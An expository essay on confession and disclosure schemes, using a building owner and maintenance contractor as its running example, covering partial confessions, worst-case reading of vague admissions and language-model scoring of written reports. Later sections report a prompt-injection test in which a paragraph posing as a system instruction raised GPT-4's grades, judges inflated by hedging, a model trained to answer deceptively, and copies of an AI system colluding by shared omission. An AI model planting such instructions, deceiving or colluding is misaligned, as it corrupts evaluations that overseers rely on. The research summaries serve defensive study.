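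A contractor expects to lose only 2 less by making the full admission than by staying silent. One that puts its chance of discovery at 0.25 expects silence to cost 25, less than the 30 charged for a full admission, so it won't confess. The owner could lower that charge to 20, but a contractor deciding whether to skip the alarm tests would then expect to lose 20 instead of 30.

A specific admission can also have costs that the owner does not set. If the contractor writes that nobody tested the alarms between March and August, a tenant might use the statement in a lawsuit. "Mistakes were made" would be much less useful to the tenant. An expected loss of 5 from such lawsuits would raise the cost of a full admission to 33, making silence cheaper. The owner would then have to cut the charge below 25 or reduce the contractor's legal risk, for example by keeping the report confidential.

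### Admitting only the smaller act

Suppose the sanction of 100 consists of 60 for the false signatures and 40 for the skipped filter changes. The contractor pays 28 percent of the sanction for each act it admits, and an inspection would uncover both. If it admits only the skipped filter changes, it pays 11.2 and risks the 60 for the signatures. With the probability of discovery still at 0.3, its expected cost is 11.2 + 18 = 29.2, slightly more than the 28 it would pay for admitting both.

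However, the owner may trust a contractor that has just volunteered a fault and inspect less, which makes the more serious breach safer to hide. If the probability of discovery falls to 0.1, admitting only the filters costs 11.2 + 6, or 17.2.

To see when this pays, let *k* be the share of the sanction that the scheme charges for an admitted act, *A* the sanction for the acts the contractor admits and *H* the sanction for those it hides. Let *q* be the probability that the owner discovers the hidden acts after a partial confession. The partial confession costs

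*kA* + *qH*,

and the full confession costs

*kA* + *kH*.

The full confession is cheaper than a partial one whenever the charge rate, *k*, is less than *q*, whatever the size of the acts. It also has to be cheaper than silence, so *k* must be less than the ordinary probability of discovery, *p*. If a partial confession lowers *q* to 0.1, the scheme has to charge less than 10 percent to get full disclosure, and a contractor planning both breaches would expect to lose less than 10 instead of 30.

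### Keeping up inspections after an admission

The simplest remedy is to stop *q* from falling. The owner can skip inspecting a breach that the contractor has fully described, but should inspect everything else as often as if the contractor had stayed silent. A confession to breaching four of 20 duties would then save the inspection of those four. This saves much less than in Kaplow and Shavell's first model, where each person could have committed only one act, so an admission left nothing to look for. A contractor that skipped only the filters loses little, because further inspections will find no other breaches.

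Before anybody learns how the scheme works, people who volunteer their faults may be more honest on average than people who don't, as the owner might object. But once contractors discover that a small confession reduces scrutiny, dishonest ones will volunteer small faults too. Breaches also tend to have common causes. A site manager who skipped the filters may well have skipped the alarm tests, so an admission could be a reason to look harder. If the admission raised the probability of discovery to 0.5, admitting only the filters would cost 41.2.

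Criminal trials in the United States have a comparable rule. A defendant may refuse to testify, but *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) notes that once a defendant does testify, most US courts let prosecutors cross-examine them on every issue relevant to the trial. The paper cites *United States v. St. Pierre* (1942), in which Judge Hand accepted that the law lets a witness suppress the truth but added that "that does not mean that it is a privilege to garble it". A defendant who testifies therefore cannot tell the favourable half of the story and then decline questions about the rest.

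### Penalties for what comes to light later

The owner can also raise the cost of a partial confession when an inspection finds what it left out. One way is to withdraw the discount, so the contractor that admitted only the filters would pay the 60 for the signatures and also the 28.8 it had saved on the filters. Another is to double the sanction for the hidden act. The table shows the average cost of admitting only the filters under each rule. Admitting both acts costs 28 under all of them.

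| Rule if the owner discovers the signatures | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sanction | 29.2 | 23.2 | 17.2 |
| Contractor loses the discount on the filters | 37.8 | 29.0 | 20.1 |
| Sanction for the signatures doubles | 47.2 | 35.2 | 23.2 |
| Both | 55.8 | 41.0 | 26.1 |

Losing the discount is enough to deter this partial confession when *q* is above about 0.19. When *q* is 0.1, even both penalties together are not enough, and the owner would have to withdraw the discount and multiply the sanction for the signatures by more than 2.3. An owner that relaxes after a confession therefore needs very harsh penalties to deter partial confessions.

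These penalties can also deter useful partial confessions. Suppose the contractor will never admit the signatures, because it would lose its licence. If the sanction doubles only for contractors that have confessed to something else, then at a *q* of 0.3 silence costs 30 and admitting the filters costs 47.2, so the contractor stays silent and nobody changes the filters. The owner can avoid this by doubling the sanction for every concealed act, whether or not the contractor has confessed to another. Silence then costs 60, admitting the filters costs 47.2 and admitting both acts costs 28, so each further admission makes the contractor better off. However, the contract or the law may cap sanctions too low for this, and the contractor must be able to pay.

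Withdrawing the discount is particularly hard on a contractor that doesn't know its whole record. Suppose it knows of breaches worth 90 and thinks there is an even chance that a former manager committed another worth 10. If it stays silent, it expects to pay 0.3 × 95, or 28.5. If it reports everything it knows, it pays 25.2 and expects to lose another 1.5 on the unknown breach, for a total of 26.7. But if discovery of the unknown breach would also cancel its discount of 64.8, the expected total rises to 36.4, and the contractor does better to stay silent.

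The owner should therefore withdraw the discount only for breaches the contractor knew about. Proving what it knew may be difficult, so the owner could instead exempt any matter the contractor had listed as a suspicion and explained. The contractor could then report its doubts about the former manager without risking the discount on everything else.

### Acts that are hard to discover

So far the example has assumed that an inspection uncovers both acts or neither. In practice, dirty filters are easy to see, while false signatures leave the paperwork looking complete. Suppose the owner discovers the dirty filters with probability 0.8 and the false signatures with probability 0.05.

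At a charge of 28 percent, silence costs the contractor 35 (32 + 3), and admitting both acts costs 28. Admitting only the filters costs 14.2 (11.2 + 3), so the contractor admits the breach that the owner would probably have found anyway and hides the dangerous one. *k* must be less than *q* for each act separately, and a uniform discount fails this condition for whatever is hardest to find. Critics of South Africa's Amnesty Committee similarly complained about applicants who confessed only to what investigators might uncover.

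The owner could offer a larger discount for acts that are hard to discover. The contractor would admit the false signatures only if the charge for them were below 3, while the skipped filters would still cost 11.2. In theory this doesn't weaken deterrence, because the contractor already expected to lose only 3 for the signatures. But tenants would have reason to be angry if falsifying fire alarm tests cost less than neglecting filters.

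It is better to make the signatures easier to discover. If the alarm panel keeps its own log and the owner starts reading it, the probability of discovery might rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Hiding the signatures would then cost 30 on average, compared with 16.8 for admitting them. Inspection money usually goes to breaches that are cheap to find, but a confession scheme gains more from inspections aimed at breaches that contractors think they can safely hide.

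### Why immunity for named acts invites long lists

If the owner grants immunity only for named acts, a cautious contractor will want to name as many as possible. Whether it does depends on how much it must pay for each act it names.

Suppose a contractor pays 28 percent of the sanction for every act it names, whether or not it committed the act. If it thinks there is a probability *b* that it committed a certain act, leaving that act out costs 0.3*b* of the sanction on average. Naming the act is cheaper only if *b* is above 93 percent, so the contractor will leave out most of its honest suspicions as well as any padding.

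Many schemes have no such charge. An amnesty is free, and some schemes charge a flat fee for the whole report. Others base the charge on the harm done, so admitting an act that never happened is free. Under any of these terms, the contractor loses nothing by listing all 20 duties, and it gains protection against breaches it has forgotten or its staff have concealed.

The penalty for incomplete confessions strengthens the incentive to make a blanket confession. Suppose the contractor knows of breaches worth 90 and suspects one worth 10. If the owner charges only for breaches that prove real, a blanket confession costs 28 percent of 95, or 26.6. Without the penalty, reporting only the known breaches costs 26.7, so the blanket confession saves just 0.1. The penalty raises the cost of that honest report to 36.4, which increases the saving to 9.8.

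A charge for false admissions would help. The owner can also require checkable details for each act and limit immunity to what those details describe. If the contractor doesn't know that its manager skipped any tests, it can't say which months' tests were skipped. If it invented the months, the alarm panel's log would show that those tests took place. An entry covering March to August would give no protection for a test missed in October, and an entry admitting "any breach of duty 12" would give none at all because it identifies no test.

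The requirement for detail shouldn't be so strict that an honest contractor loses its immunity over a small slip. If it reports that it missed a test due on 3 May, and the test was due on 10 May, the owner still learns which test to look into. A reasonable standard is whether an inspector who had read only that entry could find the breach. Padding fails because there is no breach to find, and a vague entry fails because the inspector would have to check everything the duty covers.

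### The coin-toss experiments

These comparisons assume that the contractor picks the option with the smallest expected loss. But people often confess only in part, even when a full confession would leave them no worse off.

Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *I cheated, but only a little*, studied partial confessions in five experiments with 4,167 people. According to PsyPost's *Partial confessions are attractive, but come with an emotional cost* (2014), 2,113 people took part in the first. They predicted the results of ten virtual coin tosses, reported how many they had got right, and received 10 cents for each correct prediction. They didn't know that the researchers had recorded the tosses and could check the reports against them.

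About 35 percent of participants (roughly 740 people) cheated, typically by adding around three correct predictions. The researchers then let people confess and assured them they would keep the money they had claimed. Of the cheaters, 19 percent (about 140) confessed, and 40 percent of those (about 56) admitted only some of their cheating. Partial confessions were more common among people who had cheated as much as the task allowed, and in that group they outnumbered full confessions.

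Participants lost no money whether they stayed silent, confessed in part or confessed in full, so none had a financial reason to hold anything back. Yet 81 percent of the cheaters stayed silent, and two in five of those who confessed understated what they had done. An owner shouldn't expect everyone to make a full admission just because it means losing 28 and silence means losing 30. But the experiment didn't reward confession, so we can't tell from it how many people would have told the whole truth for a larger gain.

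Another experiment tested whether other people believe a partial confession. Participants read about a man who had reported rolling a six in a study that paid more for higher numbers. One group read that he later confessed to rolling a one, which the researchers counted as a full confession. A second group read that he confessed to a five, and a third that he stood by the six. Participants found the confession to a one most believable, then the confession to a five, then the claim of a six. Peer and colleagues also found that people expect a partial confession to be more believable than none, which is part of what makes it attractive.

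This fits the worry that a small admission makes the owner less suspicious, although the experiment measured belief in a short story, not decisions to investigate. A confession to a five might also have been the whole truth, so readers who believed it hadn't necessarily overlooked an omission. PsyPost says in its introduction to the research that people judged partial confessors more harshly than those who never confessed, which is hard to reconcile with the believability ratings.

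In a second coin-toss experiment, 719 people reported their emotions just before or just after deciding whether to confess. Those who confessed only part of their cheating reported more fear, shame and guilt than those who confessed fully, cheaters who confessed nothing, and people who had not cheated. The difference was clearest among those who had cheated the most.

In another study, 357 people described a time they had confessed to something, fully or in part. Partial confessors recalled more guilt and regret, and less relief, than full confessors. The researchers could not tell whether the partial confessors regretted confessing or regretted leaving something out. People were more likely to describe a full confession when it was about infidelity, and a partial one when it was about lying or hiding the truth.

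Guilt is unlikely to help the owner deter partial confessions. Peer and colleagues found that people did not anticipate feeling worse after making one, so the feeling comes too late to affect their choice. The participants also decided for themselves how much to confess, and people who already felt guilty may have been more inclined to confess in part. All five experiments come from one team and concern individuals, mostly people who had a few cents at stake or were recalling a past event. A contractor's lawyers are unlikely to feel much guilt over an omitted breach, so the owner would do better to rely on the price.

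### Reading a vague statement as the worst it could mean

The owner can also raise the cost of vagueness by assuming the worst. Suppose the scheme charges 100 euros for each missed alarm test, and a contractor admits to missing "some" of the year's twelve. If the owner charges for an average of 6.5 tests, contractors that missed six or fewer will give the exact number, because they will pay less than 650 euros. Only those that missed seven or more will still write "some". The owner should then charge for their average, 9.5. Those that missed seven, eight or nine will now give the number as well, and the average for "some" rises to 11. Eventually only a contractor that missed all twelve has no reason to be specific, so the owner can read "some" as "twelve".

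Economists worked out this argument for sellers who know more than their customers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. He may not lie, but he can be as vague as he likes. If he labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes the box is empty. The seller therefore states the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never see the buyer again.

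Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision. Milgrom excludes the outcome in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only empty ones, because a buyer who received a precise and truthful report would be foolish to ignore it.

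The owner still needs to define a valid admission, because the argument doesn't fully carry over to confessions. The owner can read every vague statement as the worst thing it might mean, and wait for contractors to correct it, only if statements are true and easy to verify. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anybody can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. The owner must also know that the contractor has the information. If the owner thinks the contractor may have lost its records, "some" could be an honest answer.

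Confessions raise a further difficulty because the contractor, unlike the apple seller, wants to prove that a number is small. A buyer who counts six apples knows that the box holds at least six, and an owner who confirms six missed tests likewise knows only that the contractor missed at least six. To show that it missed no more, the contractor must prove that it carried out the other six, for example with the alarm panel's log. The owner should therefore ask for records of all twelve months and count any month without a record as missed. HHS-OIG has a similar rule for sampled claims with missing paperwork.

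Partial confessions are harder still to deal with. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". But when the contractor admits two breaches, the owner can't verify its claim that it otherwise kept to the contract. In an example from *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a firm that sells in New York and Boston shows investors only its New York results. Investors who know about the Boston business can suspect that it is doing badly, but others won't notice that anything is missing.

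A form with an entry for each of the 20 duties makes gaps visible, and the owner can count a blank entry as a breach unless the contractor explains it. A contractor hiding a breach of duty 12 then has to write "kept" next to it, which is a lie rather than an omission. The owner needs an inspection to expose the lie.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of these. Similarly, an owner who reads only the first three entries of each report should expect the three mildest breaches and assume that any later entry is at least as serious as the worst of the three.

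Worst-case reading can also set a price for a vague admission such as "mistakes were made". Suppose breaches of all 20 duties would carry sanctions of 500 in total. The owner could sell immunity for all of them at 28 percent of that total, or 140. A contractor with breaches worth 100 would not pay this, because silence costs it 30. The offer makes sense only for a contractor with breaches worth more than about 467, so accepting it reveals a record close to the worst possible. The owner would still have to find out which breaches to repair first.

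### Readers who are too trusting

Worst-case reading works only if readers assume the worst, and in experiments many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could disclose private information or keep quiet. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

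Deversi and colleagues added vague messages to a game of this kind. In Munich in 2017, 158 people played 15 rounds with changing anonymous partners. In each round the sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and the receiver tried to guess it. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. The sender could always stay silent. A sender who did send a message could name any range containing the true number under the flexible rule, but had to state the exact number under the precise rule. The number is like a compliance record, with higher numbers meaning fewer breaches.

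Under the flexible rule, a sender with a 2 does best by announcing "2 to 5". A suspicious receiver guesses 2, but a trusting one guesses the middle of the range, 3.5. Most senders worked this out, and for numbers from 2 to 5 the most common message was a range from the true number up to 5. Senders with a 1 stayed silent more often than they sent "1 to 5".

Some receivers guessed close to the bottom of the range, and the others guessed exactly in the middle. The researchers classified 43 percent of receivers as trusting. When senders were vague or silent, the true number was on average 13 percent of the way up the range, while receivers guessed 25 percent.

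The drawback of the precise rule was that senders disclosed less often. They disclosed something in 51.5 percent of rounds, compared with 75 percent under the flexible rule. Senders with a 0 or a 1 disclosed it at most 10 percent of the time, while those with a 3 or more usually did. Senders with low numbers could stay silent and hope for a trusting receiver. In the model, if half the receivers are trusting, the average guess after silence is 1.5, so a sender does better to stay silent with a 1 but to disclose with a 2. Contractors with the worst records may similarly stay silent when given a strict form, unless the risk of inspection, which the senders in Munich did not face, makes silence worse for them than disclosure.

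In theory, the precise rule still informs receivers better on balance. When half of them are trusting, the average squared error in the model is 1.15 under the flexible rule and 0.75 under the precise one. The experimental evidence is weaker. Under the precise rule, trusting receivers' guesses were closer to the truth by about 0.25, which was statistically significant. Suspicious receivers' guesses were slightly worse, and the average error over all receivers fell by only 0.06, but both of these differences could be chance. The average error fell by a significant 0.16 in the 70 percent of rounds where the sender followed the model's best strategy, but the researchers chose this restriction after the overall result was insignificant.

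Receivers found out the true number after every round, and under the flexible rule they learned to guess lower. Their average guess dropped from 32 percent of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19 percent in the last five, although they still guessed too high. A building owner who reads a few confessions a year, and rarely learns what they left out, has much less opportunity to become suspicious.

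The owner should therefore write the worst-case reading into the rules, so that it doesn't depend on who reads the report. If the rules count an entry without a number as twelve missed tests, a friendly official cannot take "some" to mean two or three. Deversi and colleagues describe a similar rule at the German product tester Stiftung Warentest, which gives each product an exact mark and a broader grade such as "very good". Companies may not advertise the grade without the mark.

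Such a rule needs an exception for contractors that are honestly unsure. Deversi and colleagues warn that people sometimes use vague language to express real uncertainty, and that forcing them to be precise would make readers overconfident. A contractor that has lost its autumn records might know only that it missed between three and nine tests. The owner could accept this range if the contractor proves that it carried out the other three tests and explains how to find the exact number. The owner could then charge for nine missed tests and refund the difference once an inspector has read the alarm panel's log.

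## Grading written reports when the facts are only partly known

The scores and charges described so far assume that the contractor fills in an entry for each duty, and that an inspection later shows which duties it breached. The owner may instead receive a three-page letter, and two readers may disagree about which breaches it admits. The owner also rarely knows everything that happened. An inspector may have checked the alarms but not the filters, or visited only 10 of the 50 buildings.

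University teachers have a similar task when they grade students' written reviews of each other's homework, and several methods for grading such texts were first tried on these reviews.

### Turning a letter into a list of points

Wu and Hartline built ElicitationGPT to grade students' reviews against the instructor's review of the same homework. It uses a language model to read the texts and a formula to calculate the score. An owner with an inspector's written accounts of ten buildings could use the method as follows.

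1. The model reads the ten accounts and lists the points they raise, such as whether the contractor carried out the monthly alarm tests.
2. For each account, it marks every point as affirmed, denied or not addressed. The share of accounts that report a breach becomes the base rate for that point.
3. It marks the contractor's letter about one of the ten buildings in the same way.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the letter's marks with the marks for the inspector's account of that building.

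The contractor has to write its letter before it sees the inspector's account, or it could simply copy it.

It would be easier to give a model both texts and ask for a score. Wu and Hartline tried this with GPT-4, after warning it that reviews might contain attempts to trick it. They then added a paragraph to each review, written as a system instruction to give a slightly higher score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on average. A contractor could hide a similar paragraph in its letter.

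In three university classes, the most consistent version of ElicitationGPT ranked students much as the instructor's marks for their reviews did, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65. Asking GPT-4 directly gave correlations of 0.84, 0.73 and 0.43. Wu and Hartline also compared the scores with students' overall course grades. ElicitationGPT's correlations with those grades were 0.59 to 0.65, higher than the 0.47 to 0.55 for the instructor's own marks for the reviews. The three classes had 59 students in total, so these differences could easily change with more data. With the older GPT-3.5 as the reading model, the correlation with the instructor's marks fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one class and to 0.11 in another, mainly because GPT-3.5 grouped the points badly.

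That version scored only the two topics with the most points, to exclude topics like layout, which a student can comment on without reading the proof. An owner shouldn't copy this filter, because it could drop false signatures for alarm tests if they were the only point under their topic. It is safer to weight each duty by how serious it is.

An owner also needs a rule for points that the inspector's account doesn't mention. Wu and Hartline count them as free of faults, which is reasonable when an instructor has read the whole homework. But if the inspector never looked at the alarm records, a contractor that truthfully admits the false signatures would get the score for a false admission. Lu and colleagues instead give the answer the average score it would earn at the base rate. Under the V-shaped rule with a base rate of 20 percent, that is half a point whether the contractor admits the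 false signatures, denies them or says nothing. This neither penalizes nor rewards an honest admission, so the owner should inspect the alarms before settling the score.

### What a vague sentence earns

"Mistakes were made" neither affirms nor denies anything specific about the 20 duties, so the model should mark them all as not addressed. Each unaddressed duty earns half a point, so the letter scores 10, the same as a blank form. Adding another page of regret doesn't change the score, and a blanket confession in prose does no better on average than one on the form.

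An evasive sentence is harder to grade, because its score depends on how the model words the points. If a point reads "alarm testing was inadequate", the contractor earns full credit for writing that testing "fell behind schedule". If it reads "the contractor signed for alarm tests that nobody carried out", the same sentence doesn't address it and earns half a point. Before using the list, the owner should therefore reword any point that a mild phrase could satisfy.

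The owner also needs a rule for grading hedges. Lu and colleagues note that a text can express a probability, as in "the base case is likely correct", but their system has only three marks. In their homework data, students either took a definite position on a point or said nothing about it, but confessions contain many sentences such as "some tests may not have taken place". If the owner counts these as not addressed, a contractor that knows about the breach loses half a point by hedging.

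Silence about a breach also earns half a point, which is generous to partial confessions. Suppose the contractor breached four duties and admits only the log and the filters. Its letter earns 11 points, and admitting the other two breaches would raise this to 12. The owner could instead require a statement that the list is complete, and treat every duty the letter omits as one the contractor denies breaching. The partial confession then earns 12 points and the full one 14, so completing the list gains the contractor two points instead of one.

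All of this assumes that the model reads the letter correctly. Wu and Hartline prove that one safeguard holds even if it doesn't: a reporter who knows nothing about the case can't expect to score better than by saying "I don't know", whatever tricks the text contains, including hidden instructions that make the model misread it. The model turns the letter into some set of marks, perhaps the wrong ones. But because the author had no information about this building, the marks are no more likely to fit its record than the record of any other building in the group. Under a proper scoring rule, no such set of marks does better on average than stating the base rates.

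A guilty contractor has the facts, so this proof doesn't cover it. For an informed reporter, Lu and colleagues rely on the further condition that the model is less than 50% likely to get each mark in the report wrong, in which case honesty is still the best strategy. They also point out that a badly chosen list of points gives nobody a reason to lie. But such a list can still leave breaches out, so the owner should add points from the contract itself.

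### Scoring against a second account

Sometimes the owner has no inspector's account, or none it trusts. The building's caretaker may have described the same year, from memory and with some mistakes. If the caretaker and the contractor wrote independently, the main reason for their accounts to agree on details should be that both describe what happened in that building. The owner can therefore use the caretaker's account as a reference without assuming it is correct.

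Mutual information measures how much reading one text helps somebody predict another, averaged over many cases. It is zero if the texts are unrelated. Suppose the contractor admits missed alarm tests at 20 of 100 buildings, and caretakers complain of missed tests at 20. If the two lists had nothing to do with each other, about four buildings would be on both. In fact 16 are. One version of the measure, based on total variation, takes the gap between the actual share and the chance share for each of the four combinations of answers, adds the gaps and halves the sum:

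(0.12 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.24.

If the contractor admits missed tests at all 100 buildings, 20 buildings are on both lists, the number expected by chance, so the measure is zero. It is also zero if the contractor admits nothing.

Rewording or padding a letter can't raise its mutual information with the caretaker's account. Anyone with the original letter could make the same changes, so the new version can't help them predict the caretaker's account any better than the original did. This is called the data-processing inequality, and it holds as long as whoever changes the letter learns nothing new about the case.

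In theory, a contractor that reversed every answer would score as well as an honest one, because a reader who knew about the habit could reverse them back. The practical versions avoid this by having a language model read the words in their ordinary sense. But nobody can calculate the mutual information of whole texts exactly, so these versions only estimate it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, show that if the estimate is never off by more than some amount, rewording can raise the expected score by at most twice that amount. They also warn that the error may be large for a kind of manipulated text that the model handles badly.

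### Removing credit for generic statements

If the owner only counts how many of the caretaker's statements the letter supports, he will reward generic admissions, because they fit almost any building. He can correct for this by subtracting the letter's agreement with an account of some other building.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) describes an earlier method that does this with whole reports. A language model reads pairs of reports, some about the same thing and some shuffled, and judges whether both reports in each pair seem to come from the same source. The score is the share of real pairs it recognises plus the share of shuffled pairs it rejects, minus 1, which has the same form as Youden's index.

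Xu and colleagues first split the reference into single statements. The model then checks whether the report supports each one. The score is the share of statements the report supports in the matching reference, minus the share it supports in an unrelated one.

A vague confession about a building might read, "Our records were not always complete, and we did not always respond as quickly as we should have." A specific confession about the same building might read, "Nobody tested the alarms between March and August, and we skipped the June filter change."

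| Statement | Vague confession | Specific confession |
|---|---|---|
| *Caretaker of this building* | | |
| Nobody tested the alarms from March to August | no | supports |
| Nobody changed the filters in June | no | supports |
| The maintenance records had gaps | supports | no |
| The contractor was slow to answer complaints | supports | no |
| *Caretaker of another building* | | |
| The lift was out of service for two weeks | no | no |
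| Boxes blocked a fire door in October | no | no |
| The maintenance records had gaps | supports | no |
| The contractor was slow to answer complaints | supports | no |
| **Score** | 2/4 − 2/4 = 0 | 2/4 − 0/4 = 0.5 |

Each confession supports half of its own caretaker's statements, so the two would score the same without the subtraction. A blanket confession would support every statement about a breach in both accounts, so it would also score about zero.

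A drawback of the subtraction is that the contractor gets no reward for truthfully admitting the gaps in its records, because the other building had the same problem. This matters little if the common faults are minor. But if the contractor had falsified alarm tests at most of its buildings, the method would give almost no reward for the most important admission. The result also depends partly on which other building happens to be chosen, so Xu and colleagues normally averaged over four unrelated references.

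False admissions go almost unpunished. If the contractor invents a specific breach, probably neither caretaker's account will mention it, and the score stays the same. A blind guess about one building is as likely to match the other building's account as that building's own, so on average it doesn't change the score either. The owner still needs a separate penalty for false admissions and a way to check some of them.

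### How the measures did in tests

Xu and colleagues compared these measures with language models that graded the texts directly. They used seven data sets: three of peer reviews (two from students' coursework and one from a machine-learning conference), two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Four of the seven included numerical ratings by people.

The researchers made six kinds of change that should lower a report's score because they remove or corrupt information. They swapped the report for one about a different case, deleted every other sentence, or deleted every other sentence and had a model fill the gaps. They also cut reports to about a tenth of their length, reversed the overall verdict, or had a model write a new report from only an outline of the case, such as a paper's abstract. A measure failed if its average score didn't drop significantly.

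Another six changes added no information, so they should not raise the score. The researchers rephrased the report, added filler sentences, made its tone more or less favourable, hedged its claims, or exaggerated them. A measure failed if its average score rose significantly. Not every change made sense for every data set, which left 37 tests of information loss and 30 of inflation.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Failed information-loss tests (of 37) | Failed inflation tests (of 30) |
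|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Information, word by word | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Information, whole report | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Information, by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The word-by-word measure asks how much more probable a language model finds the reference text after reading the report.

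On every data set with human ratings, one of the judges agreed most closely with those ratings. But the judges failed between 18 and 26 of the 30 inflation tests. The hedging test is the most relevant to confessions, since hedging turns a firm claim into a noncommittal one. Hedging raised the scores given by all four judges on all five data sets where the researchers tried it. Better prose may explain some of the increase, because a language model did the rewriting and simple rephrasing often raised the scores too. Either way, a contractor that had a model soften its confession could expect a higher mark from such a judge.

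The statement-level measure, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide which statements a report supported, passed all 30 inflation tests. The same model failed 20 of the tests when used as a judge, so the difference comes mainly from the question it was given. Xu and colleagues chose this measure for its correlation with human ratings before they ran the other tests, so they did not select it for passing them.

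A measure that gave every report the same score would pass all 30 inflation tests, so passing them isn't enough. The whole-report measure also passed them all but missed 15 of the 37 losses of information. A few details are probably enough to show that two texts concern the same case, so a report can lose half its facts and still match. Random variation also makes a rise in score harder to detect, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are noisy. The statement-level measure is the stronger result because it failed only three of the information-loss tests.

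In all three of those failures, on one set of summaries and both sets of answers, the measure did not reliably penalize reports written from an outline. These reports are fluent and on topic but short on detail, so they are the closest match in the tests to an evasive confession. The judges did worse than the measure and often rewarded them. On medical answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the outline-based versions more than one standard deviation higher than the originals, and GPT-5-mini scored them about one standard deviation higher.

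These tests did not involve confessions. A reviewer has little reason to hide a flaw in somebody else's paper, while a contractor reporting on its own work chooses its words to protect itself. The researchers also fixed the list of manipulations in advance, but a company that submits hundreds of reports, or an AI system trained to raise its score, could find tricks not on the list. Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for such tricks. The judges were fairly small or older models, and a stronger one might be harder to fool.

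The statement-level measure agrees only modestly with human ratings, which is another reason for caution. An owner could use it to choose which letters to examine more closely, or to compare two versions of a scheme over many letters, but it is too crude to set the penalty for a single contractor.

### Paying for agreement with another reporter

So far the caretaker has had no stake in the score. If the owner rewards both reporters, each account can serve as the reference for the other. Economists call this peer prediction. In 2005, Miller and colleagues proposed paying each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, honesty is then each person's best choice if the others are honest, even if nobody ever learns the truth.

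One person's observations must be related to the other's. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a proposed scheme for honest grading that broke this condition by scoring each grader against a number deliberately made independent of what that grader had seen. A grader who always gave the same mark would have done at least as well as an honest one, and the project's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies peer prediction to prose. Its system decides which web pages a language model should use to answer a question. To score a page, the system takes a list of claims from the other pages, so authors can't choose the claims their own pages are tested on. A model then marks whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The page earns credit for agreeing with another page about the same claim, and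 loses credit to the extent that its position on one claim matches the other page's position on a different claim.

The second step removes the reward for giving the same answer every time. Suppose the contractor and the caretaker both know about the four breaches among the 20 duties and report them honestly. They agree on every duty. If we compare the contractor's answer on one duty with the caretaker's answer on a different duty, they match about two-thirds of the time, because most duties were kept. The contractor's score is the difference between these two rates, about one-third. If the contractor admits everything, it agrees with the caretaker on 20 percent of duties, but their answers also match on 20 percent of the pairs of different duties, so it scores zero. It also scores zero if it denies everything, because both rates are then 80 percent.

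In Jiang and colleagues' main experiments, each question came with some reliable pages and some that contained false claims or hidden instructions. Filtering the pages by this score raised the share of correct answers from 25 to 72 percent on one data set and from 16 to 77 percent on another. The best alternative, which kept only claims that most pages supported, reached about 39 and 38 percent.

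In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a related method on language models. A small model predicts one system's answer to a question, then predicts it again after seeing a second system's answer. The more the second system's answer improves the prediction, the larger that system's reward. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with this reward. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. When language models instead judged the answers directly, they did worse than chance at identifying deception by models five to 20 times their size.

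Those were mostly exam questions, which several systems could answer correctly. But a confession often concerns something that only the reporter knows. The caretaker can see the dirty filters but may not know who signed for the alarm tests. The people who do know probably work for the contractor, and they have reasons to protect it.

### Collusion and cheap agreement

Two reporters can defeat peer prediction by agreeing on a story. If the contractor and the caretaker choose any four minor duties and both report breaches of them, they score about one-third, the same as they would for reporting the real four. The score depends only on whether their answers match on the same duties and not on different ones.

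Jiang and colleagues tested a cruder kind of coordination by adding four sources that contradicted every claim. A score based on majority agreement rewarded the four and ranked a malicious page above the honest ones, while their own method scored the four close to zero. Their method therefore protects well against coordinated blanket answers, but the test doesn't show what would happen if the four had agreed on a detailed lie. Qiu and colleagues likewise prove their results only for systems that deceive independently, and name collusion as an open problem. Copies of one AI system could make the same omission for the same reason, without communicating.

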